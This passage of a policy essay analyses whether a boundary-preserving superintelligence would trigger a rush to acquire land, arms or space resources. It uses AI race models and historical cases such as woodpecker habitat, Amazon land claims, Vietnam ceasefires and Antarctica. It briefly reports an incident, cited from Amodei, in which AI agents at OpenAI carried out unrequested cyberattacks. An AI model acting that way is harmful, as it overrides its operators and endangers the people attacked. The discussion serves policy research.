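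This changes with the information the teams have. The table shows the risk of disaster calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, again for two teams and $\mu=1$.

| Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1/2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1/3 | 0% | 50% | 30% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader who can see a rival close behind. Narrowing the gap from 100 and 0 to 60 and 40 reduces the risk in every case, but by much less when teams know how capable they are. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought ignorance was the realistic case because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Laboratories now compare their models on public benchmarks, so the other two columns probably describe them better. More competitors also raise the risk when no team knows any team's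 capability, including its own. With five teams and an enmity of one third, the risk is 40 percent instead of zero.

A freeze can protect the losers only if the winner's AI works as intended, and the model captures this by giving everyone a payoff of zero after a disaster. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the model leaves out the incentives that lead the teams to invest in the race. They also list later models that add rewards and sanctions between rivals, or changes in the cost of computing power.

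Their own model, published by the American research organisation RAND, has two countries that each choose between baseline and accelerated development. The country that gets AGI first receives $A$ and the other receives $B$. If either has accelerated, both pay a cost $c$ for the extra danger. A cautious country facing an accelerating one still comes first with probability $x$, which is less than a half. If your rival is cautious, accelerating raises your chance of being first from one half to $1-x$. Doing so is worthwhile if

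$$\left(\tfrac12-x\right)(A-B)>c$$

Take $x=0.2$ and $c=10$. If the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0, accelerating adds 30 to a country's expected payoff before subtracting $c$. Both countries therefore accelerate and expect 40 each, although they would expect 50 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the winner gets 60 and the loser gets 40, accelerating adds only 6, which is less than $c$, so neither country wants to accelerate first.

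But if one country thinks the other is accelerating anyway, it will accelerate too, whatever the gap, because it faces the danger either way and can at least improve its odds of building AI first. A freeze that narrows the gap therefore makes restraint possible but not certain, and each country still needs a way to check what the other is doing.

In a second version, Abraham and colleagues let AGI arrive with a fixed probability each round, while both countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If the payoffs are 100 and 0, restraint is stable only if it earns each country at least 2.2 more per round than accelerating alone would when AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, and at least 20 more when the chance is 50 percent. With payoffs of 60 and 40, restraint is stable even if accelerating earns a country up to 0.4 more per round at a 10 percent chance, or up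 to 4 more at a 50 percent chance. A higher chance of arrival therefore makes restraint harder to sustain when the gap between payoffs is wide and easier when it is narrow. In this version, each country chooses one strategy and keeps it, which real governments don't do.

### How much being first is worth

Whether a freeze would narrow the gap also depends on how large the gap would be without one, which nobody knows. Abraham and colleagues leave the size of the first-mover advantage for others to estimate. They say the first country could gain markets, military strength and influence over standards. They also say a laggard might learn from the leader's work and end up ahead, and a rushed project might have accidents that turn the public against it.

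Patell and Guest give one reason to expect a large advantage, which is that a small lead could grow if AI systems help to build better ones. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its successors. He also says that this is happening across the industry. If several companies get the same boost at about the same time, the race speeds up but no company necessarily gains a larger lead.

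Leads between companies have not been permanent so far. Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) describes Anthropic as currently winning the race against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. But neither company has a superintelligence, and a lead that was temporary among chatbots could become permanent once AI does all the research.

Countries might also gain more from using AI well than from inventing it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares AI competition to a marathon in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that handles accidents well could overtake one that started earlier.

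A freeze that binds the winner makes losing less terrible if the winner could otherwise take everything. If the first mover's advantage would otherwise be small, a freeze could make losing worse. Suppose being first is worth an extra 5 a year and the discount rate is 5 percent. If rivals catch up after two years, the lead is worth about 9 today, and each side spends about 2 on the race. If the first superintelligence prevents anyone from building a second, as Neyman's night watchman would, the lead lasts forever, so it is worth 100 and each side spends 25.

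People who doubt that the first AI would bring lasting dominance have the most reason to worry about a freeze that starts with the first AI. Letting others build comparable systems under the same rules, or giving everyone access to the first one, could reduce the problem, but either would make it harder to be sure that the freeze would last.

Beliefs about the advantage matter even if they are wrong. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This matches what the models predict, though it is weak evidence about what real officials would do. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy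 for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also say the danger comes from expecting an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict.

### Attacks by the side that is falling behind

A country that expects to lose the AI race can stop competing, spend more, or try to prevent anyone from winning. The political scientist Robert Powell explained why a declining power might choose to fight even if both sides know everything about each other's strength and intentions. The rising side has no reason to keep its word once it is strong, a commitment problem like the one that weakens a leader's promise of restraint. Patell and Guest cite Powell's 2006 article as the standard account of how a shift in power can make bargaining collapse.

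In a simple example, two countries share 100 this year, and everything after this year is worth 1,000. If they fight now, each has an even chance of taking everything, but the war permanently destroys a fifth of it. Fighting now is therefore worth $0.5\times0.8\times1{,}100=440$ to each. Next year, one country will have a superintelligence, and the other's chance of winning a war will fall to 10 percent. From then on, the weaker country can expect only what it could win by fighting, which is $0.1\times0.8\times1{,}000=80$. Even if the rising country hands over all of this year's 100, peace is worth only 180 to its rival, so the rival attacks now to get the 440 it expects from war.

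Both countries would prefer almost any deal that gave each of them more than 440, and there is enough to give them that. They can't reach such a deal because the rising country can't commit to keeping it. A superintelligence that reliably protected the other country could hold the rising one to the deal, which may be the strongest reason to think that a freeze would prevent war.

But in the example, the weaker country prefers peace only if it gets at least 34 percent of everything that comes later. A guarantee of its present territory and factories would fall far short of that if nearly all future wealth came from elsewhere. Nuclear weapons would do more to discourage war. If a war destroyed nine tenths of everything, fighting would be worth only 55, less than the country could get this year alone.

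Sabotage takes fewer resources than war, and some researchers expect it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described what they call mutually assured AI malfunction. According to the summary in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The name alludes to mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

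*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American policy institute IAPS, breaks the deterrence argument into steps. In this argument, China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. China therefore acts to stop this, if necessary by striking the computing and energy infrastructure that training requires, and the United States backs down to avoid a world war. A freeze would undermine the first step if China trusted that it would keep its territory and a good share of future wealth under the freeze.

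Buying ahead of the freeze could undo some of this, because a country that built data centres only to increase its holdings could appear to be seeking dominance. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, adds that the victim of a cyberattack or covert sabotage might not be able to tell who carried it out, which makes such attacks harder to deter by threatening retaliation.

Researchers disagree about how likely preventive attacks are. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out a framework of variables that affect the risk instead of assuming that a shift in power must lead to war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr notes that great powers afraid of subjugation have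 sometimes started preventive wars, and he recommends restraint, assurance and resilience.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the fear of such attacks weakens the case for racing. One reason for the United States to race is the belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true and states put survival first, China has strong reason to stop an American project by force. They argue that the same two assumptions also imply a greater risk of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy at home. Rejecting the assumptions removes much of the reason to race.

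A freeze with a known date would also tempt a country that was behind in AI but had a strong army to seize territory first. Suppose it could take a province that yields 5 a year. The province is worth about 9 if a rival with a superintelligence would take it back after two years, but 100 if the AI will protect whatever borders exist when it arrives. A general promise to respect borders could therefore encourage a last-minute invasion that would otherwise have been pointless. Designers could exclude recent conquests, but they would have to define "recent", and governments with old grievances would dispute the cutoff.

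Uncertainty about the date isn't obviously safer. Sarah Kreps argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that the main danger is a long period in which states can't tell how close their rivals are, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed itself is the danger, because competitors are already neglecting safety and security to keep up. Transparency alone wouldn't solve Powell's problem, which doesn't depend on confusion, because a country that knows exactly when it will become helpless also knows how long it has to act. Kreps's argument is stronger where the real shift in power would be small and states might exaggerate it.

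### The 2026 proposals to limit the pace

During 2026, people inside the leading laboratories began to ask for limits on the race. In July, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that employees had asked the American government to help build a plan for slowing down. In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Elon Musk responded favourably.

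In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Greg Brockman at the end of that month, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal would require safeguards before each increase in capability.

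These proposals concern speed and safety rather than holdings, but they would affect the same calculation as a freeze. In the RAND model, a country races if the extra chance of being first, multiplied by the gap between the payoffs for winning and losing, exceeds the harm from the added danger. A freeze narrows that gap, whereas an enforced speed limit makes it harder to get ahead by accelerating. Suppose the payoffs are 100 and 0 and the harm is 10. If a cautious country's chance of being first rises from 20 to 45 percent, its gain from accelerating falls from 30 to 5, and restraint becomes stable even though losing is as bad as before.

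Greater fear of accidents would help too. In his essay, Amodei cites an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, and warns that a more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage. In the model, this raises $c$. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND analysis, also finds that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation. But if AI is also speeding up AI research, the gap may be growing too, and it isn't clear which change is larger.

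A speed limit also tends to keep competitors in the order they held when it began. Amodei presents this as an attraction, saying that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. Karpf, who supports regulation but not self-regulation by the industry, points out that Amodei runs the leading company. The start of the limit would act as something like a baseline date, so a laboratory that expects a limit has a reason to get ahead before it begins.

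The proposals leave the gap between the great powers mostly as it is. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also acknowledges that a company that stays ahead to set a good example speeds up the whole field. People who race for these reasons fear what others would do with the AI, so protecting existing property would reassure them only if it also limited the AI's other uses.

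OpenAI's limit could lower the stakes of building AI first, since a less capable AI gives its owner less power over everyone else. It might also rule out a freeze, because stopping every government from crossing a border may require capabilities far above any limit people would accept. Even if laboratories agreed to train their models more slowly, they could still compete for chips and electricity to use when the limits rose.

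## What people did when they expected holdings to be frozen

People have often expected a government, a treaty or a ceasefire to freeze who held what, or what owners could do with it, and some of them rushed to act first. The most useful evidence compares people who had more reason to expect the change with people who had less. A story about a rush is much weaker evidence on its own, because people also clear land and attack their neighbours when no freeze is coming.

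### Pine forests and woodpeckers

The best comparison comes from forestry. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied private forest owners in North Carolina. The red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird, nests in old pines. American law forbids owners to damage its habitat once it lives in their trees, but lets them cut suitable trees that are still empty. A single colony could cost an owner between 30,000 and 200,000 dollars in timber, so anyone with maturing pines and woodpeckers nearby had a reason to cut early.

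Let $\gamma$ be the probability that the birds move in and $\delta$ the probability that the authorities then notice. Logging at the best time brings in $B_D$, restricted land earns only $B_A$, and cutting too early costs $C_D$. The owner cuts early if

$$\gamma\delta\,(B_D-B_A)>C_D$$

Someone who buys an asset in case an AI freezes holdings makes the same kind of comparison.

Between the US Forest Service's surveys of 1984–85 and 1989–90, owners harvested 32 percent of the 1,199 suitable plots. Lueck and Michael counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot and adjusted for tree age and species, site quality and timber value. A 50-year-old stand had a 44.1 percent chance of being cut if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9 percent chance if there were 171, as in the area where the birds were most common. An increase from 7 colonies to 171 also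 lowered the harvest age by 3.3 years. Lueck and Michael think a few owners probably changed their plans a lot, since the average would fall by three years if one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70.

So some owners rushed to cut, but most didn't. Lueck and Michael estimate that early cutting removed between 5,090 and 15,144 acres in the southern coastal plain, at most 1.6 percent of the mature pine there. The loss still mattered to the woodpeckers, because that much forest could have housed 25 to 76 colonies.

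The comparison is a good one because all these owners faced the same law, but places with many woodpeckers may differ from other places in ways the data don't capture. Another problem is that the number of colonies within 5 miles, where the risk should be greatest, had no statistically significant effect. Lueck and Michael suggest that restrictions may already have prevented some owners this close to colonies from cutting.

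An earlier paper, *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael 1998), found that industrial landowners responded to the risk but other private owners did not. If that holds more widely, firms and well-staffed governments will probably prepare for a freeze long before ordinary households do.

List, Margolis and Osgood (2006), in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, found a similar response near Tucson, Arizona, after the authorities published a map of land that might become protected habitat for a small owl. Owners of land on the map developed it about a year sooner than they otherwise would have. The land also lost value when the map came out, which suggests buyers took the threat of restrictions seriously.

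Lueck and Michael cite a more dramatic case from a newspaper. In spring 1999, North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, and within a few months landowners had drained 15 to 20 times as much as they usually did in a year. The landowners knew the rules were coming and that they had little time before enforcement began.

The studies are good evidence that some owners act before a rule takes effect. But these owners were hurrying to use land they already owned in ways they would soon lose the right to. People who expected a boundary-preserving AI would instead hurry to acquire things they could then keep. People often react more strongly to a threatened loss than to an equal gain, so the response to a protective freeze could be weaker.

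### A cut-off date that moved

In the Brazilian Amazon, people take land in the hope that the state will later recognise their claims. Much of the forest is public land that the government hasn't assigned to any use. Land grabbers occupy it, clear the trees to show that it is in use, and wait for a chance to buy it cheaply or get a title. The law is supposed to limit this by excluding anyone who arrived after a cut-off date. A 2017 law moved that date from 2004 to 2011 for areas of up to 2,500 hectares.

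The government denied that it was rewarding invasions. According to Climate Home News, the official in charge of regularising land in the Amazon said nobody should assume that occupying public land would lead to a title. But anyone who had arrived in 2008, four years after the old cutoff, now qualified. Imazon's *10 Essential Facts About Land Tenure Regularization in the Brazilian Amazon* (2021) counts changes to seven land laws between 2017 and 2020 that made it easier to privatise public land there.

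Any one claimant still had a poor chance of legal recognition. Carrero's *Land grabbing in the Brazilian Amazon* examined a frontier area of about 300,000 square kilometres and found that 90.5 percent of the claimed land didn't comply with the law. Almost half of it lay in protected areas. By 2017, changes in the law had legalised 4.2 percent of the land that people had illegally claimed in the national environmental register in 2014. If a title were the only benefit, it would have to be worth about 24 times the cost of the claim to justify a 4.2 percent chance. But a small chance can be enough, because owners can cheaply enter their own claims in the register and keep cattle on cleared land while they wait for recognition.

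It is much harder to show that moving the date made people clear more forest. In southern Amazonas, satellites recorded two clearings of more than 1,500 hectares in the ten years before Jair Bolsonaro became president in 2019, and nine in roughly the next three years, averaging about 2,070 hectares. Each cost around $353,000 to clear and prepare, so the people behind them had capital. But Bolsonaro's government also weakened environmental enforcement, and land grabbers who expect no fine have reason to clear forest even without hope of a title.

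In *Stimulus for land grabbing and deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, Brito, Barreto and colleagues estimated that, under the 2017 law, 19.6 million hectares were at risk of future deforestation and the government could lose 5 to 8 billion dollars in the short term by selling 8.6 million hectares below market prices. These figures estimate what was at risk. Measuring a rush for land would require comparing land where claimants expected an amnesty with similar land where they didn't.

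Brazil's Forest Code, which requires landowners to keep part of their land under natural vegetation, also has a baseline date. As Camara (2023) explains, owners who had cleared too much before 22 July 2008 must restore the vegetation or buy quotas from owners who have more than the code requires. Clearing the protected share after that date is illegal and leads to fines. Congress passed the code in 2012, too late for anyone to respond to the final version by clearing land before the date. But someone who had seen Congress move the date for occupied land might doubt that it would keep this one.

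### Free land in the American West

American homesteading is the standard example of a wasteful race for land. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, a settler could gain ownership of 160 acres after living on the land for five years, or after six months by paying $1.25 an acre. In *The Race for Property Rights*, Anderson and Hill (1990) argued that rules like these led people to settle too early, as racing claimants do in Lueck and Miceli's model. Families spent years in poverty to hold plots that couldn't yet support a decent farm.

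Anderson and Hill (1981), in *Establishing Property Rights in Energy*, had already described how the rules made settlers plough land better suited to grazing, plant trees where they made no sense and build irrigation systems that couldn't pay. Anderson and Hill contrast this with the claims clubs that settlers formed in places the government hadn't yet opened. A club registered each member's claim, protected it and settled disputes. Clubs generally required no unnecessary improvements, and some didn't even require members to live on the land. Anderson and Hill's explanation is that club members kept whatever they saved, while the lawmakers who wrote the Homestead Acts had no stake in keeping costs down.

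Their other example is North Sea oil. In the 1960s, Britain awarded exploration licences largely to the companies that promised to drill most. The minister said that the promised work would cost at least 80 million pounds and that he had pressed some applicants to offer more. An auction would also have cost the companies a great deal, but the money would have gone to the Treasury rather than into unnecessary wells. If a future AI gave more weight to assets that people had occupied or developed, it would encourage the same waste.

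Anderson and Hill rely on historical examples and don't estimate when settlers would have arrived under different rules. *De Facto and De Jure Property Rights* (Alston, Harris and Mueller, 2009) compares the Australian, Brazilian and American frontiers, where settlers sometimes limited waste and conflict through informal rules and sometimes failed to.

At noon on 22 April 1889, a gunshot opened part of Oklahoma to anyone who could reach a plot first, and several similar openings followed. Allen and Leonard (2020), in *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, collected the timing and location of more than 73,000 claims from five of these rushes and one lottery. The quality of the land best explains when people claimed it. Land records also show that newspapers greatly exaggerated the crowds. When the government opened 3.5 million acres of Cheyenne and Arapaho land in 1892, the land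 was free and everybody knew the date, but about four fifths was still unclaimed at the end of the day because people didn't race for dry plains they couldn't farm.

Most homesteading also came late: around 69 percent of the homesteads issued between 1862 and 1960 date from after 1895. This doesn't rule out a race, because even racing claimants wait until a plot is worth the cost of claiming, and much of the West wasn't worth it until decades after 1862.

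Douglas Allen and Bryan Leonard argue in *Why the Rush?* (2026) that the United States used the homesteading rush to secure territory by filling the land with settlers who would hold it, rather than by using its army. If they are right, some of the effort that looks wasted to an economist who counts farm income helped establish sovereignty. A government that expected an AI to freeze borders could similarly pay its citizens to move to a disputed region before the baseline date.

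### Fighting up to the last hour

A ceasefire that leaves each army where it stands is probably the closest historical parallel to a freeze of holdings. In Vietnam, both sides knew roughly when one would come. *Vietnam* (Le Gro, 1985), a US Army history by an officer who served on the American staff in Saigon, describes two communist attempts to seize land before a ceasefire.

In October 1972, the North Vietnamese pressed for a ceasefire agreement by the end of the month, and from the middle of the month their troops attacked widely to gain control of land and people. The talks broke down, and by the end of October the South Vietnamese had reversed nearly all the gains. When an agreement was close again in January, the attackers in the Central Highlands waited until the night of 26 January to move into the villages, and their attacks reached full strength on the morning of the 28th, as the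 ceasefire began. They expected international observers to arrive, find them holding the villages and prevent a counterattack.

The ceasefire observers weren't there. The communists contested about 144 hamlets in the region around Saigon between 23 and 29 January, compared with 96 in October, but they still held only 14 by 3 February and none four days later. They lost more than 2,000 soldiers in that region. Further north, they took Sa Huynh, a small fishing port, the day before the ceasefire and lost it again by 16 February. Le Gro records their outrage at losing land they considered theirs because they had held it when the ceasefire began.

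South Vietnam was taking land too. Its marines pushed up the coast and reached the mouth of the Cua Viet river on the day the ceasefire began. Reuters' *South Vietnam* (1973) reported heavy fighting on four fronts on 19 January, a day after government sources in Saigon said a ceasefire would come within two weeks. Observers at the time saw the fighting as a struggle for territory.

The United States also rushed to get weapons to South Vietnam before the ceasefire. The agreement let the two sides in South Vietnam replace old equipment only piece for piece, so whatever an army owned at the ceasefire would be its limit afterwards. Between 23 October and 12 December 1972, the United States shipped about 105,000 tons of equipment there. North Vietnam also sent a great deal south, but Le Gro attributes this to its heavy losses and says it wasn't worried about restrictions after the ceasefire. By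 his account, the limit hurried only the side that expected to be bound by it. Le Gro worked for one of the parties, so his account of North Vietnam's motives needs some caution.

The timing is still persuasive, because when the expected date moved from October to January, the attacks moved with it. The Americans also confirmed the plan through documents they captured and prisoners they questioned.

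The Korean War allows a comparison within a single conflict. In November 1951, the negotiators agreed that the existing front would become the ceasefire line if they signed an armistice within 30 days. During those 30 days, neither side could gain territory in the settlement by taking another hill, and the ground fighting died down. The negotiators missed the deadline, so the line again depended on where the armies stood when an armistice was signed. In July 1953, two weeks before the armistice, Chinese forces launched a large offensive near Kumsong and took ground that they kept. Both episodes have other explanations. By late 1951, neither army expected to win the war with a big advance, and in 1953 China also wanted to punish South Korea's president for trying to wreck the talks.

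Armies sometimes race for land before a ceasefire, as they did in Vietnam, but that one case doesn't show how often this happens or that fighting usually surges because a ceasefire is near. Warring parties are more likely to agree to a ceasefire when the conflict has been especially bloody, as in South Sudan in June 2018, so the violence may be a cause of the ceasefire. Fighting also tends to be lighter while negotiations are under way.

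### Antarctica before and after 1959

Countries also rushed to claim Antarctica, but mostly before a freeze on claims seemed likely. By the mid-1940s, seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. Each tried to strengthen its case through activity on the continent. In January 1939, Norway announced a claim days before a German expedition reached the same coast and dropped metal markers from aircraft. Britain began building bases in 1944, partly to resist Argentina, which then built its own, as did Chile. In 1952, Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. A year later, British marines tore down Argentine and Chilean huts on Deception Island.

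Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959, and it took effect in 1961. Under Article IV, a country that signs neither gives up its own claim nor recognises anyone else's. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

When President Eisenhower invited the other countries active in Antarctica to negotiate in May 1958, he proposed freezing the legal situation there. A large part of the continent was unclaimed, and no country claimed it in the roughly three years before the freeze began or has claimed it since. The United States and the Soviet Union both had the ships and bases to do so, but they only reserved the right to make claims in future.

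Antarctica is the clearest case in which countries could foresee a freeze on territorial claims and didn't rush to make new ones, but Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty may not be the reason. The ice produced no income. The two superpowers wanted access to the whole continent, and claiming one part would have made it harder for them to reject other countries' claims. Scientists from the twelve countries had also worked there since 1957 on the understanding that their stations wouldn't affect sovereignty. Above all, the treaty wasn't going to recognise any claim, so a late one would have secured very little.

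Countries kept building in Antarctica after the Antarctic Treaty froze territorial claims in 1961. Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its Esperanza base to give birth, which she did in January 1978, and Chile opened a small settlement for families in 1984. These acts have no legal effect on either country's claim while the treaty lasts, but they might help if it ended. Countries also began competing for votes in the treaty's meetings. A country that joins later gets a vote only if it does substantial research in Antarctica, for example by setting up a station. In the 1980s, while the members were negotiating rules for mining, Brazil, China, South Korea and Uruguay all built stations on King George Island, which is relatively easy to reach.

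An AI's designers could copy Article IV by announcing that the AI would not recognize anything acquired after the announcement. People might still compete for whatever it did recognize, such as votes in the body that supervised it.

### Contests in the laboratory

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the experimenter controls what is at stake and randomly assigns the rules each participant faces. In a typical contest experiment, each participant gets some money and can spend part of it on something like lottery tickets. One ticket wins a prize, and nobody gets back what they spent. The contest model predicts how many tickets people would buy if they cared only about their expected earnings.

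People usually buy more when they expect holdings to be frozen. Roman Sheremeta's 2013 review, *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, covers 30 experiments. In the median experiment, participants spent 72 percent more than predicted. If four people compete for 100 dollars, the predicted spending is 18.75 dollars each, or 75 dollars in total. Spending 72 percent more would bring the total to 129 dollars, so the group would lose 29 dollars by competing.

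Sheremeta discusses several reasons people overspend to win, including mistakes, a dislike of earning less than others and the pleasure of winning. In one of his own experiments, more than 40 percent of participants spent money trying to win a prize of zero. If governments and company heads behave similarly, a rush could start while a freeze is still too unlikely, under the model, to be worth preparing for. However, most of the participants were students playing for small sums, and a finance ministry has more time and more people to notice that it is overspending.

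Game theorists often expect people to cooperate more if they will meet again, because each can punish the other later. In *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (2014), Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas studied a situation in which people who will meet again could cooperate less, because the winner of a fight has a lasting advantage over the loser.

Suppose two sides share 100 each round and each must spend 10 on arms, so peace leaves each with 40. If they fight, the war destroys 40 of that round's 100 and the winner takes the rest. The winner also gets all 100 in every later round and no longer needs arms. With even odds, a side that fights averages 20 in the current round after arms spending and 50 in each later round, compared with 40 per round under peace. Fighting therefore means 20 less now and 10 more in each later round, so a side that cares only about the average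 does better by fighting if it expects more than two later rounds.

McBride and Skaperdas varied how long participants could expect the game to continue. Participants chose to fight more often when they could expect a longer game, as the theory predicted. This supports the worry that states would take greater risks for gains that a superintelligence would make permanent. But in the example, fighting is advantageous only because it removes the need for arms later, and a freeze that everyone trusted would remove that need for both sides without a war.

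Neither line of research includes a freeze. An experimenter could add one fairly easily by telling some groups that their holdings in round ten will determine their shares of a later prize, and others that the computer has already recorded the holdings that count. Recording holdings in a random round would be closer to the situation with AI.

### When people rushed and when they didn't

People can rush to act before a freeze without knowing its date, though a known date helps. The landowners in the woodpecker case knew only that the birds might arrive. They could act anyway because felling was permanent and the timber sold for good money. Soldiers who capture a hamlet have to keep defending it, and the attackers of October 1972 lost almost everything because the ceasefire didn't come when they expected. Nobody knows when a superintelligence will arrive, which should make people more willing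 to buy things they can hold cheaply for years, such as land or mining rights, than to seize a neighbour's province and defend it for an unknown length of time.

Whether people rushed depended partly on how much they had to sacrifice. Land grabbers in Brazil could enter a claim for very little, and forest owners who cut early gave up little timber income. On the Cheyenne and Arapaho lands, the plots were free, but keeping one took years of work, and most of the land went unclaimed on the first day.

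People also have to believe that someone will recognise what they take. The communists in Vietnam timed their attacks for observers they thought would confirm their gains. Brazilian claimants had seen the government accept people who arrived after its original cutoff. In Antarctica, the proposed treaty offered no one recognition.

If enforcement is weak before the freeze date, people can rush to take things. If it is still weak afterwards, the rush can be pointless because someone else can take the things back, as the South Vietnamese did. The incentive to rush is therefore strongest when enforcement is weak before the date and strong after it. A boundary-preserving superintelligence could create an extreme form of this combination, because no comparable enforcer would exist the day before it arrived and nobody could defy it the day after.

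Freezes that caused no rush are harder to find because people seldom write about them. One probable example is the 1964 decision by African governments to respect the borders their countries had at independence. Most of these countries were already independent, so taking a neighbour's land before the vote would have gained them nothing under the rule. Morocco and Somalia, which claimed territory from their neighbours, rejected the decision. There were border wars before and after it, but no general scramble to move borders before the vote.

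The cases here overrepresent rushes, because historians are more likely to describe a freeze that caused one. Suppose that 10 out of 100 expected freezes cause a rush. If historians describe all 10 and only one in 20 of the others, about two thirds of the recorded cases will involve a rush, although the true figure is one in ten. People remember Oklahoma for its land rush, and armies name their offensives, which makes them easier to remember than quiet weeks. Even Lueck and Michael picked a species whose protection was unusually costly to landowners and had caused bitter disputes. But their sample includes every owner who did nothing, so it can show how many people near an expected freeze carried on as before. To learn how often people rush before treaties and ceasefires, someone would have to list all the foreseeable freezes, including those that caused no rush.

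## Whether space would belong to whoever claims it first

A rule that protects existing holdings works best where things already have owners, as most land, factories and mines on Earth do. Beyond Earth, people own only satellites, equipment landed on other worlds and the few hundred kilograms of rock they have brought back. An AI could protect all of this and still leave open who gets the Moon, the asteroids, nearly all of the Sun's light and every other star. If these go to whoever reaches them first, states and firms have a reason to prepare now, whatever the AI does about property on Earth.

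### Outgrowing everyone else

Only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light reaches Earth. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson rounds this to one part in a billion and asks whether a country could use the sunlight that misses Earth to dominate all others economically without attacking anyone.

Davidson begins with growth on Earth. Once AI can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, so a bigger economy grows faster. In the simplest version, an economy that starts at $Y_0$ has by time $t$ reached

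$$Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

where $k$ is a constant. This goes to infinity at a finite date, which no real economy can do, but it shows how a lead widens before growth hits a limit. Suppose two economies that don't trade start with 60 and 40 percent of world output. Nine tenths of the way to the larger one's date, it has 86 percent of the total. When 99 percent of the time has passed, it has 98 percent.

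Trade and copying both make it harder for a leading country to outgrow the rest. If the other countries trade among themselves, the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. It also has to stop them from copying its technology. Davidson doubts it could do this without a large, coordinated effort, partly because its own companies would want to sell abroad. When the leader reaches the limits of technology and stops growing, the others catch up.

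Space could make such a lead permanent. A country with 90 percent of world output that took 90 percent of the solar system's resources would still have them after everyone else had the same machines. Davidson leaves open whether claiming resources in space would also increase a country's share. A country with 60 percent of output might get just 60 percent of the new resources, especially if the others understood the stakes. Applying an exponent to economic size, as Maresca does to wealth, gives an idea of how much the contest would have to favor the larger economy. If shares were proportional to the square of economic size, a country with 60 percent of output would get 69 percent of the resources. For it to get 90 percent, the exponent would have to be about 5.4.

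*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares an early grab for space with the expansion of Russia. Partly thanks to better weapons, Russia multiplied its territory by 50 between the mid-1500s and 1900, and it still owes much of its power to that land. But Britain and Spain also conquered enormous territories while they were ahead, and lost nearly all of them. If an AI protected every holding, all early acquisitions would last as Russia's did.

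A rule that only forbids crossing boundaries wouldn't stop a country from claiming space first, because collecting unclaimed sunlight takes nothing from its neighbours. Dalrymple's night watchman would step in only if somebody fell below a minimum of natural resources. Neyman's ban on premature claims to space would apply even if nobody did, which is presumably why a watchman needs one.

How soon anyone would want the energy depends on how fast electricity use grows. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) suggests that AI could raise that growth from 3 percent a year to 15 percent. (Smith works at Blue Origin, a rocket company.) The world now uses about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, and about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth. Electricity use would equal all that sunlight in about 366 years at 3 percent growth, or 77 years at 15 percent. At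 a discount rate of 5 percent, a dollar received in 77 years is worth about 2 cents today, so an ordinary investor has little reason to claim an asteroid for the energy it might help to collect. The energy matters now mainly to people who expect a superintelligence to shorten the wait, or who care about the far future for its own sake.

### Dividing the stars once

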